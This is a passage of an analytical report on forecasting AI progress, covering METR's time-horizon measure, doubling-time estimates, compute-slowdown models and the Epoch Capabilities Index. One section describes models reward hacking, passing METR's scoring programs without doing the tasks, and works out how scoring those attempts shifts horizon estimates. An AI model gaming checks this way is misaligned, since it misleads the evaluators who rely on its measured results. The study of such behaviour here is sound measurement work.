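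Those dates were only an illustration, but a four-year gap requires strong assumptions about costs. If costs fell by a factor of 10 each year, the 2031 system would have to start at 10,000 times the affordable price. With a factor of 5 it would have to start at about 600 times that price, and with a factor of 1.7, about 8 times. Lifland expects new capabilities to become cheap quickly, so he thinks the definition changes his forecast much less than it does in the commenter's example.

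## Why did forecasters turn from compute counts to the length of tasks AI can do?

By late 2025, counting OOMs depended on secret figures for RL compute, and on disputed exchange rates between kinds of compute and disputed estimates of algorithmic progress. Researchers can measure METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, with only access to the finished model. The measurement reflects whatever pretraining, RL and inference contributed. Horizons have also grown steadily enough that forecasters can extend the trend to estimate when AI will complete tasks of a given length.

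### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. The shortest take a skilled person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick the shell script from a list of file names. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster.

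To measure how long each task takes, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience, who made more than 800 attempts over 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, though researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks. On tasks of a minute or more, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Leaving out the failures probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are, because many of the people who failed would have needed more time.

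Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, working as an agent that can run programs and read the results. METR records every attempt as a success or a failure and fits a curve for each model:

success probability = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns log-odds into a probability. With natural logarithms, the formula is equivalent to

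odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β,

so when t equals h the odds are 1 and the model succeeds half the time.

Suppose a model completes 80% of 30-minute tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its odds are 4 on the short tasks and ¼ on the long ones. These are equally far from even odds, so the curve crosses 50% halfway between the two lengths on a logarithmic scale:

h = √(30 × 480) = 120 minutes.

The odds of success fell by a factor of 16 while the tasks became 16 times longer, so β is 1. The curve then predicts the success rate at any other length.

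| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 4 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 0.5 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 0.25 | 20% |

This model has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. Real results are less smooth than the curve. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

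Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. In the 2025 paper, the line runs from GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, to o3, with 110 minutes.

### How fast the horizon has grown

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks. Poleg's dashboard shows METR's later fits for 26 models, with data to April 2026.

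| Source | Release dates in the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4x |
| METR, January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6x |
| METR, January 2026 | 2023 to 2025 | 131 days | 6.9x |
| METR, January 2026 | 2024 to 2025 | 89 days | 17x |
| Poleg's dashboard | 2019 to April 2026 | 188 days | 3.8x |
| Poleg's dashboard | 2023 to April 2026 | 129 days | 7.1x |

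The choice of starting year changes the growth rate almost fivefold. The 89-day figure is the least certain, because it depends on few models and METR gave no interval for it. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January data, estimated growth of roughly 10x a year, or a doubling every 110 days.

The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks: the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the new ones. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, to 214 minutes, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and so measure a slightly different trend.

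Most 2026 estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. In May, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, gave 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, and in June Anthropic described a doubling "roughly every four months". In November, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributed a four-month doubling time to METR's original plot. That plot showed seven months, so the four-month figure must come from the later data.

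### Why forecasters adopted it

Researchers had long struggled to compare old and new models. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, models learn to pass each benchmark within a few years, and scores on its harder replacement aren't comparable with scores on the old one. No single test was easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR put both on the same scale by measuring tasks by how long they take humans.

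The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 shows why this mattered after 2024. GPT-5 had perhaps 0.4 OOM more training compute than GPT-4. On the January 2026 tasks, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, a 61-fold increase, or almost six doublings in 29 months. A forecaster who used the horizon could see this gain without knowing how much of it came from RL, longer answers or better data. But the forecaster has to assume that whatever drove the growth, including the growth in compute, will continue.

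Forecasters began using the measure almost immediately. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a month after METR's result. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the fast scenario in *AI 2027* used a scale like METR's and predicted that by late 2026 models would complete coding tasks that take a person months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take more than a year. The project's December 2025 model still counts effective compute, but uses the time horizon to estimate how much an automated coder needs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

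Forecasters have also estimated horizons for models that METR hasn't tested. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined benchmark score, correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the best models in late 2026 could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Tasks that long are well beyond the range in which METR trusts its measurements.

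The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that AI companies compete for the highest horizon and that Wall Street studies the chart for signs of a slowdown. This popularity adds little evidence, because most of these users rely on the same METR data. Second Thoughts complained that readers had taken the 2025 paper as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years, although it measured only software tasks.

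### From a doubling time to a date

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster chooses the horizon that a milestone requires and counts the doublings still to come:

doublings needed = log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon)

waiting time = doublings needed × doubling time

Kwa and colleagues applied this method to tasks that take one work-month, or 167 hours. That is 91 times o3's horizon, or 6.5 doublings. At 207 days per doubling, AI would reach that length 3.7 years after o3's release in April 2025, at the end of 2028. Their own extrapolations, which allow for uncertainty in the trend, ranged from mid-2028 to mid-2031.

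No one knows what horizon an automated coder would require. The table uses three possible values and counts a work-year as 2,004 hours. It starts from Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 and whose horizon METR estimates at about 12 hours.

| Required horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 3.8 | January 2027 | May 2027 | February 2028 |
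| One work-year | 7.4 | November 2027 | July 2028 | January 2030 |
| Ten work-years | 10.7 | September 2028 | August 2029 | November 2031 |

The choice of doubling time moves the projected date for AI to complete work-year tasks by more than two years. The starting point also matters. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. With a four-month doubling time, AI would reach work-year tasks in December 2028 if it started at 5 hours, or in September 2027 if it started at 66.

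Many forecasters also assume that AI will speed up AI research, which would shorten the doubling time. If the pace of progress doubles a year after the starting date, three of the 7.4 doublings will already be complete, and the remaining 4.4 will take two months each instead of four. The wait for AI that can do work-year tasks would then fall from 29.5 months to 20.8, moving the date from July 2028 to October 2027.

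A gradual speed-up gives a similar answer. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at four months, the wait is

4 × (1 − 0.9^7.4) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 21.7 months.

On this assumption, however, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, so AI would meet any requirement before mid-2029. The assumption therefore determines much of the result. METR tested a curve of this general kind on models up to March 2025, and a constant doubling time fitted much better.

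The best outside estimate of the current speed-up comes from METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In thezvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Lifland gives METR's guess for that share as about 80%, which would make AI's contribution about 1.7x (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). After reading the study, he moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher forward by about three years.

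This evidence is hard to check. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. The estimate also covers only one company's benchmark scores.

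Even if the 1.9x figure is right, a forecaster shouldn't simply divide a four-month doubling time by it, because a doubling time that includes 2026 models already reflects some of the help AI gave their developers. Only acceleration beyond that should bring the forecast date forward.

### Too few long tasks

The suite behind the 2025 paper had 14 tasks of eight hours or more. METR raised that to 31 in January 2026, but had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. With the larger suite, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon narrowed from 110–1,268 minutes to a still-wide 170–729. Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could hardly set an upper limit on its horizon. Lee reports that David Rein of METR publicly stressed how noisy the estimate is. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements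 above 16 hours are unreliable.

Kwa and colleagues answered the general worry about noise by arguing that if METR's tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon is too high by a similar factor, so the slope hardly changes. This argument works well over the whole series but less well for the period since 2024, because only the newest models complete many of the longest tasks. An error in the length of those tasks therefore moves only the last few points.

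*How to game the METR plot* similarly argues that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves even one more task is almost certain to continue the trend. This overstates the problem, since a model that solved no more tasks than its predecessor would fall below the trend line. But there are so few long tasks that solving one more can change the estimated rise in the horizon.

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time a human needs to do it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. They found that difficulty hardly increases between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, and rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time elsewhere. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one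 of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed the easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 in late 2024, so a fit that starts in those years may overstate how quickly horizons grow beyond half an hour.

On March 3, 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in regularisation, a part of its fitting procedure that discourages extreme values. METR says the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or five to six weeks of progress if horizons double every four months. If the cut applied only to the newest model in a two-year series, the doubling time would lengthen from 89 days to about 92. The mistake therefore affects a forecast much less than the number of long tasks does.

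A larger problem is that some models find ways to pass the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR flags suspicious attempts with language models and keyword searches, and several people then decide how to score them. In June 2026, METR's estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how such attempts were scored, and METR said the figures were not robust.

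A small calculation shows how much the scoring rule can matter. Suppose a model passes half of the tasks at some length, and one in five of those passes comes from cheating. Assume a β of about 0.58, the value implied by Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons, and that cheating shifts the log-odds equally at every length.

| Treatment of the cheated attempts | Success rate at that length | Estimated horizon |
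|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 50% | 100% |
| Discard | 44% | about 68% |
| Count as failures | 40% | about 50% |

So the same attempts can give horizons that differ by a factor of two. The effect is larger when the curve is flatter, because a small change in the success rate then moves the 50% point a long way along the time axis. A forecaster comparing two models needs to know that METR scored both the same way.

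### Half the time, on tidy software tasks

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, since a worker who fails half the time isn't reliable. He notes that the 80% chart has a similar shape but much lower values. In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter, and the gap has been larger for some newer models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, about the same as older models.

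METR replies that the 50% and 80% trends are almost parallel, with doubling times of 207 and 204 days in the 2025 data. It expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate but can't measure them well, because a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short. If the trends are parallel, requiring higher reliability delays the date AI reaches a given horizon by a fixed amount. If horizons double every four months, a four- to sixfold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is 2 to 2.6 doublings, or a delay of 8 to 10 months. Opus 4.5's 10.7-fold gap is 3.4 doublings, or nearly 14 months.

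METR's tasks also cover a narrow range of work, drawn from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with horizons of different lengths. Witkin adds that the human sample is small and biased, and that the tasks leave out much of what makes real work hard, such as coordinating with other people, managing scarce resources and facing serious consequences for mistakes.

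Kwa and colleagues tested part of this criticism by scoring their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness". Models did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. The researchers also asked models to make changes that METR's programmers had already made to its software. Contractors new to the code took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the models' success rates were about what the contractors' times would predict. A two-hour task on METR's scale may therefore take someone who knows the code well under half an hour.

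In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America, summarising coverage in MIT Technology Review, says the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Because RL works best on tasks with checkable results, time horizons on those tasks may grow faster than the ability to do research.

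Companies have begun to publish success rates on their own work, which allow a more direct test. Naam calculates that models complete real tasks of up to about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% reliability. He adjusts OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons inferred from ECI scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly than the METR trend from June to October.

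The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, its November update on how AI agents contribute to its research, partly support him. OpenAI gives success rates for research tasks that take two to four hours and four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to these rates gives an approximate horizon for each month, if the tasks are treated as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale.

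| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Agents at OpenAI became much better at tasks they had usually failed, but only slightly more dependable on short ones. The 80% values are less reliable than the 50% values because they are extrapolated well below the shortest tasks in the data. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress.

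Dates projected from these figures are later. Starting from 2.2 hours in October 2026, a work-year is 9.8 doublings away. At five months per doubling, the trend reaches it in November 2030, more than two years after the July 2028 date in the earlier table. Some of the difference comes from measuring in different hours. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the code, a work-year on METR's scale corresponds to only about 110 to 400 of their hours. The trend would reach that range between February and November 2029.

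## Does task length still depend on compute growth?

Forecasters can extend METR's trend in task length without a figure for compute, but compute grew exponentially over the same years. If that growth caused the trend, task length will grow more slowly once companies can no longer add chips at the same pace. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how large the resulting delays could be.

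### From spending to a proportional trend

They first estimated how much compute OpenAI had used for research and development (R&D) each year from 2018 to 2025. They took spending figures from OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then converted dollars into FLOP by guessing which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how intensively it ran them. The estimates cover training and experiments but not inference. On a logarithmic plot, they form a roughly straight line with nearly the same slope as the time horizons of OpenAI's models.

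Two equations connect the lines:

horizon = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how quickly methods improve. E is the compute spent on experiments, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ measures how much additional experiments help.

If E grows exponentially, A soon grows at λ/β times the same rate. If training and experiment compute also grow in step, then

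growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute,

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the methods stay the same. Since both growth rates have been constant, γ must have been constant too, which makes F a power law. Halving the growth of compute would then halve the growth of the horizon.

If γ is constant, models built with the same methods at different sizes should also fall on a straight line when horizon is plotted against compute on log scales. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, over about four OOMs of training compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, and 95% after they corrected for Meta training its small and large models on the same text. They estimated γ at 0.454, so ten times the training compute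 multiplies the horizon by 2.8, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the compute.

This is limited support, as they acknowledge. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores, measured the Llama models less carefully than METR usually does, and saw some levelling off among the largest models.

Task length may follow a power law in compute because models make errors at a steady rate as they work. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance of completing a task of T tokens without an error as e^(−L×T), where L is the model's prediction error per token. That chance is 50% when T = 0.69 ÷ L. Since L falls as a power of compute, T rises as a power of compute. But by the paper's figures, halving L, which doubles T, takes about 90 times more training compute, whereas Whitfill and colleagues' slope implies a doubling for 4.6 times. A steady error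 rate would therefore explain the power law but not its slope.

### The projected delays

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast of future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. These projections imply that compute will keep growing at about its old rate until around 2028 and then slow. After 2030, they assume growth continues at the 2029–2030 rate.

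| Milestone | Returns to compute | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | Constant | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | Constant | About 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | Constant | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success | Falling | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth they require comes after the slowdown begins. Suppose the horizon's growth falls to a third of its old rate at the start of 2028. A milestone that the old trend would have reached in January 2029 would arrive in January 2031, and one that it would have reached in mid-2030 would arrive in mid-2035.

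The last row allows for the levelling off among the largest Llama and Qwen models. If each OOM of compute adds less than the one before, the same milestone requires more compute, and more of that compute has to be added during the years of slow growth. A slight curve in data from two model families can therefore move the forecast for longer tasks by five years, while hardly changing it for short ones.

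The results also depend on OpenAI's projection. If R&D compute instead grew 2.5x a year, Epoch AI's figure for recent growth in AI chip sales, the horizon would double about every nine months under the proportional rule, instead of every seven. That slowdown is far milder than the one used for the table.

### Two straight lines and a cause

Two exponentially growing quantities look proportional whether or not one causes the other, and many AI quantities have grown exponentially. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives doubling times for several of them. The last column shows each doubling time divided by 6.8 months, the paper's figure for METR's 80% horizon.

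| Series | Doubling time | Horizon doublings for each doubling of the series |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading models | 5.3 months | 0.8 |
| Parameters of leading models | 8.9 months | 1.3 |
| Nvidia computing power installed worldwide | 9.8 months | 1.4 |

A forecaster could build a proportional rule on any of these, or on the number of researchers, and it would fit the past about as well. The rules would give different forecasts only when the series stopped growing together, so data from before a slowdown can't show how much the slowdown matters. The conclusion about its effect comes from the equations, which assume that experiments are the only input to better methods.

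The growth rates may also have changed over time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures clearly accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. METR's time horizons have also doubled faster since 2023 than over the whole period, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the fit to the newer measurements as slightly less linear. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise only 1.8-fold from 2024 to 2025, though FLOP would have risen more because computing got cheaper.

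The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is a harder test, and the rule fails it. The framework implies that algorithmic efficiency improved about 3.5x a year, with an interval of roughly 2x to 37x. GPT-5 came 2.4 years after GPT-4 and used about 0.4 OOM more training compute:

effective compute = 0.4 + 2.4 × log₁₀(3.5) ≈ 1.7 OOMs

predicted horizon growth = 10^(0.454 × 1.7) ≈ 6x

The measured horizon grew 61-fold, which would require 3.9 OOMs of effective compute with γ at 0.454. That is close to the 4 OOMs that the AI Futures Project's model assigns to this step. Either software improved much faster than 3.5x a year, or part of the increase in horizon was easier to achieve than the rest.

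The second explanation fits Nguyen and Fithian's finding that difficulty is flat between two and 30 minutes. GPT-4 started at 3.5 minutes, so much of the 61-fold increase lies in that range. The rise from 30 minutes to GPT-5's 214 is only sevenfold, close to the predicted sixfold. The match may be partly luck, but it suggests that a power law could hold above 30 minutes while failing across the whole range.

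### Inference and software

The equations also have no term for inference compute. If some of the recent growth came from longer attempts, the equations wrongly count it as a result of training or better methods. Slower growth in R&D compute would not directly affect that part of the growth.

The omission matters less for METR's horizons than for exam scores, because METR measures models near their plateaus, which depend mostly on training. Inference could also make the delays longer, because developers have a limited supply of chips, and the more they use to serve users, especially on long agent tasks, the fewer they have left for experiments.

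A larger disagreement is over software progress. Whitfill and colleagues' estimates imply that algorithms account for 46% of the horizon's growth. Software improving 3.5x a year alongside training compute growing 4.4x a year gives

log(3.5) ÷ (log(3.5) + log(4.4)) ≈ 0.46.

In one model, software progress needs ever more experiment compute, so it slows when compute growth slows. If software kept improving at its old rate, halving compute growth would cut growth in task length by only 27%. Even if compute stopped growing, a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to about 15 months.

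Growth in research staff might keep software progress going when compute growth slows. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which researchers contribute to better methods alongside compute. Assuming OpenAI's staff grows 1.6x a year, they found that halving compute growth would cut the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses staff growth of about 2.3x a year, which would lower the cut to about 40%. Even that is close to proportional, and staff growth may also slow if investment does.

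AI could also do the research. Tadepalli treats the 46% share as the part of the horizon's growth that software alone can supply, and asks whether progress could accelerate with compute and human staff both fixed. For that to happen, AI must take over new research tasks quickly enough and need less and less compute for the tasks it already does. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability.

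Tadepalli's model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out possible shortages of compute for training and experiments. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiment compute is the only limit on better methods. These assumptions are nearly opposite, so the truth probably lies between them. Neither paper measures how many experiments a laboratory full of AI researchers would need.

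### When each doubling takes less compute

The AI Futures Project also maps effective compute to horizon, but not with a power law. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 podcast interview, Lifland says the project plots horizon against the logarithm of effective compute instead of calendar time. Each doubling of the horizon takes a fixed fraction of the OOMs the previous one took. The project's first version, from 2025, used a fraction of about 0.9.

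The effect is easiest to see by starting from Whitfill and colleagues' slope, which puts the cost of a doubling at log₁₀(2) ÷ 0.454 ≈ 0.66 OOM. With a fraction of 0.9, the second doubling takes 0.60 OOM, the third 0.54, and so on. The total for n doublings is

0.66 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ (1 − 0.9).

| Number of doublings | Total OOMs, constant cost | OOMs for the latest doubling, falling cost | Total OOMs, falling cost |
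|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.60 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 0.44 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 0.26 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 13.3 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | 0 | 6.6 |

If effective compute grows by a steady 1.14 OOMs a year and each doubling of task length needs the same amount of growth, every doubling takes seven months. If each doubling needs less growth than the one before, the first takes seven months, the fifth 4.6 and the tenth 2.7. The trend on METR's chart then curves upward instead of following a straight line, and the time horizon becomes infinite once effective compute has grown by 6.6 OOMs.

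This curve still depends on compute. If effective compute stops growing, so does the horizon. If its growth halves after the fifth doubling, the remaining 3.9 OOMs take 6.9 years instead of 3.4. But the sixth doubling would take about eight months and the eighth less than seven, so after a brief slowdown the horizon would again appear to grow as fast as it did at the start. A steady trend in task length could therefore hide a large slowdown in the growth of effective compute.

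Lifland gives two reasons why successive increases in task length should take fewer OOMs. AI should eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, and a trend can only reach an infinite horizon if it bends upward. He also thinks that longer tasks require fewer new skills. An agent that can plan and correct its mistakes over 100 years of work needs few new skills to manage 500 years, whereas going from one minute to five requires many separate abilities. He set the newer model's fraction mostly from his own sense of how hard such steps are, giving some weight to past data. This judgement matters a great deal, because at 0.99 the horizon becomes infinite only after 66 OOMs and the curve is practically straight.

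The data show little sign of the bend so far. Lifland expects success rates to fall less steeply with task length as models get better at long tasks, but said this did not seem to be happening yet. Nguyen and Fithian found that using the same steepness for every model was more accurate than METR's original method, which fits each model separately, on 11 of 12 measures. That result and the steady rise in difficulty above 30 minutes both fit better with each doubling of task length requiring the same amount of progress than with later doublings requiring less, though METR has too few long tasks to rule out a bend beyond a day or so.

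In the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, gets an automated coder in 2029 if task length grows faster than exponentially and in 2034 if it grows exponentially, with other settings unchanged. Exponential growth with a four-month doubling time gives 2030. Kokotajlo doubts that the speedup since 2024 is the start of faster-than-exponential growth, because progress on other benchmarks sped up at the same time.

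Lifland, like Whitfill and colleagues, expects compute growth to slow within a few years unless AI has automated much more work by then. Companies can't keep raising investment and chip production at the present rate, and Anthropic can't keep roughly tripling its research staff every year. *METR Time Horizons* suggests that growth could last until about 2030, after which continuing it would cost trillions of dollars. In the project's December 2025 update, slower projected growth in compute and staff pushed back the forecast of a superhuman coder by about a year, and treating experiment compute as an input added roughly another year.

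Data could be a further limit. Sourbut (2026), in *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?*, suspects but is unsure that growth in time horizons depends mostly on data. If he is right, a forecaster would need to know how quickly developers can produce training tasks as well as how many chips they can buy.

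## Did progress slow as cheap reinforcement-learning scale-ups ran out?

Whitfill and colleagues project a slowdown in compute that is still some years away, but three forecasts from 2025 were about the near future. Epoch AI expected RL compute to catch up with the rest of training compute, perhaps by 2026, and thought reasoning models might then improve more slowly. It also expected GPT-6 to take more training compute than GPT-4.5. Ord expected one more cheap tenfold increase in RL after GPT-5. By the autumn of 2026, the GPT-6 forecast had very probably come true, while the broadest public measure of progress showed no slowdown.

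### The capabilities index to September 2026

That measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI fitted separate straight lines to the ordinary models and the reasoning models that set records when they came out. The record rose 6 points a year for ordinary models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and has risen 14 points a year for reasoning models since September 2024. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that progress sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to 15.

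OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and it scored 167. That is slightly above the 165.3 that the line for reasoning models reaches when extended to that date, and within Epoch AI's 90% interval for a new record, 162.0 to 170.8. Astra scored 17 points more than GPT-5 did 13 months earlier, a gain of about 16 points a year.

The record had hardly moved in the months before Astra. GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.7 in April, and Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June. On 2 September the record was almost 3 points below the trend line, and a forecaster looking for a slowdown could easily have reported one. Part of the gap came from the release schedule. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety tests. Scores at the top of the scale are also less certain than they used to be. The 90% interval was less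 than 3 points wide for o1 and is more than 6 points wide for Fable 5.

The AI Security Institute's May 2026 estimate that METR's 80% horizon doubles every four months also shows no slowdown, but METR can no longer measure the newest models well. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* interpreted OpenAI's success rates on real research tasks as flat in the first half of the year. OpenAI's later figures support that interpretation only for reliability, since the implied 80% horizon had barely changed by October, while success on two- to four-hour tasks had doubled.

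### How large a slowdown to expect

Neither Epoch AI nor Ord quantified the slowdown. In its 2025 forecast, Epoch AI allowed that reasoning models might keep improving quickly, because better data or algorithms might have produced most of their gains. Ord's exchange rates, which count an OOM of RL as a third of an OOM of pretraining, allow a rough estimate of the slowdown if we assume that algorithms add 0.5 OOM a year, inference stays the same, and the ECI rises in proportion to effective compute.

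When RL compute grows by 3 OOMs a year and pretraining compute stays constant, effective compute grows by 3 ÷ 3 + 0.5 = 1.5 OOMs a year. Once RL growth slows to about 0.6 OOM a year, that rate depends on whether developers also scale up pretraining.

| Case | Effective compute per year | ECI points per year | ECI in September 2026, starting from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL keeps growing 10x every four months | 1.5 OOMs | 14 | 165 |
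| RL slows to 4x a year, pretraining also grows 4x | 1.3 OOMs | 12 | 163 |
| RL slows to 4x a year, pretraining stands still | 0.7 OOM | 6.5 | 157 |
| Measured | unknown | 16 | 167 |

The measurements rule out the third case, in which nothing replaces the cheap RL, by about 10 points. They can't rule out the second case, because 163 is inside Epoch AI's interval. Ord's rates favour pretraining, so a developer that returns to it loses little when RL slows. Cheap RL scale-ups could therefore have ended on schedule without visibly affecting the index.

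### Compute behind the models of 2026

OpenAI said that Astra came from its largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman confirmed the number of chips but would not discuss the model's size or architecture. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive giving a similar figure and identifies the chips as Grace Blackwell. The article gives the figure as 100,000 server racks, but each rack holds 72 GPUs, so Huang must have meant GPUs.

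A Blackwell GPU has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 30% utilisation, the run would have performed

100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day.

OpenAI hasn't published the length of the run, so the table shows compute estimates for three assumed lengths. It compares them with the earlier estimates for GPT-5 (5 × 10²⁵ FLOP) and GPT-4.5 (2 × 10²⁶ FLOP), and with the 2024 trend line, which had reached 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026.

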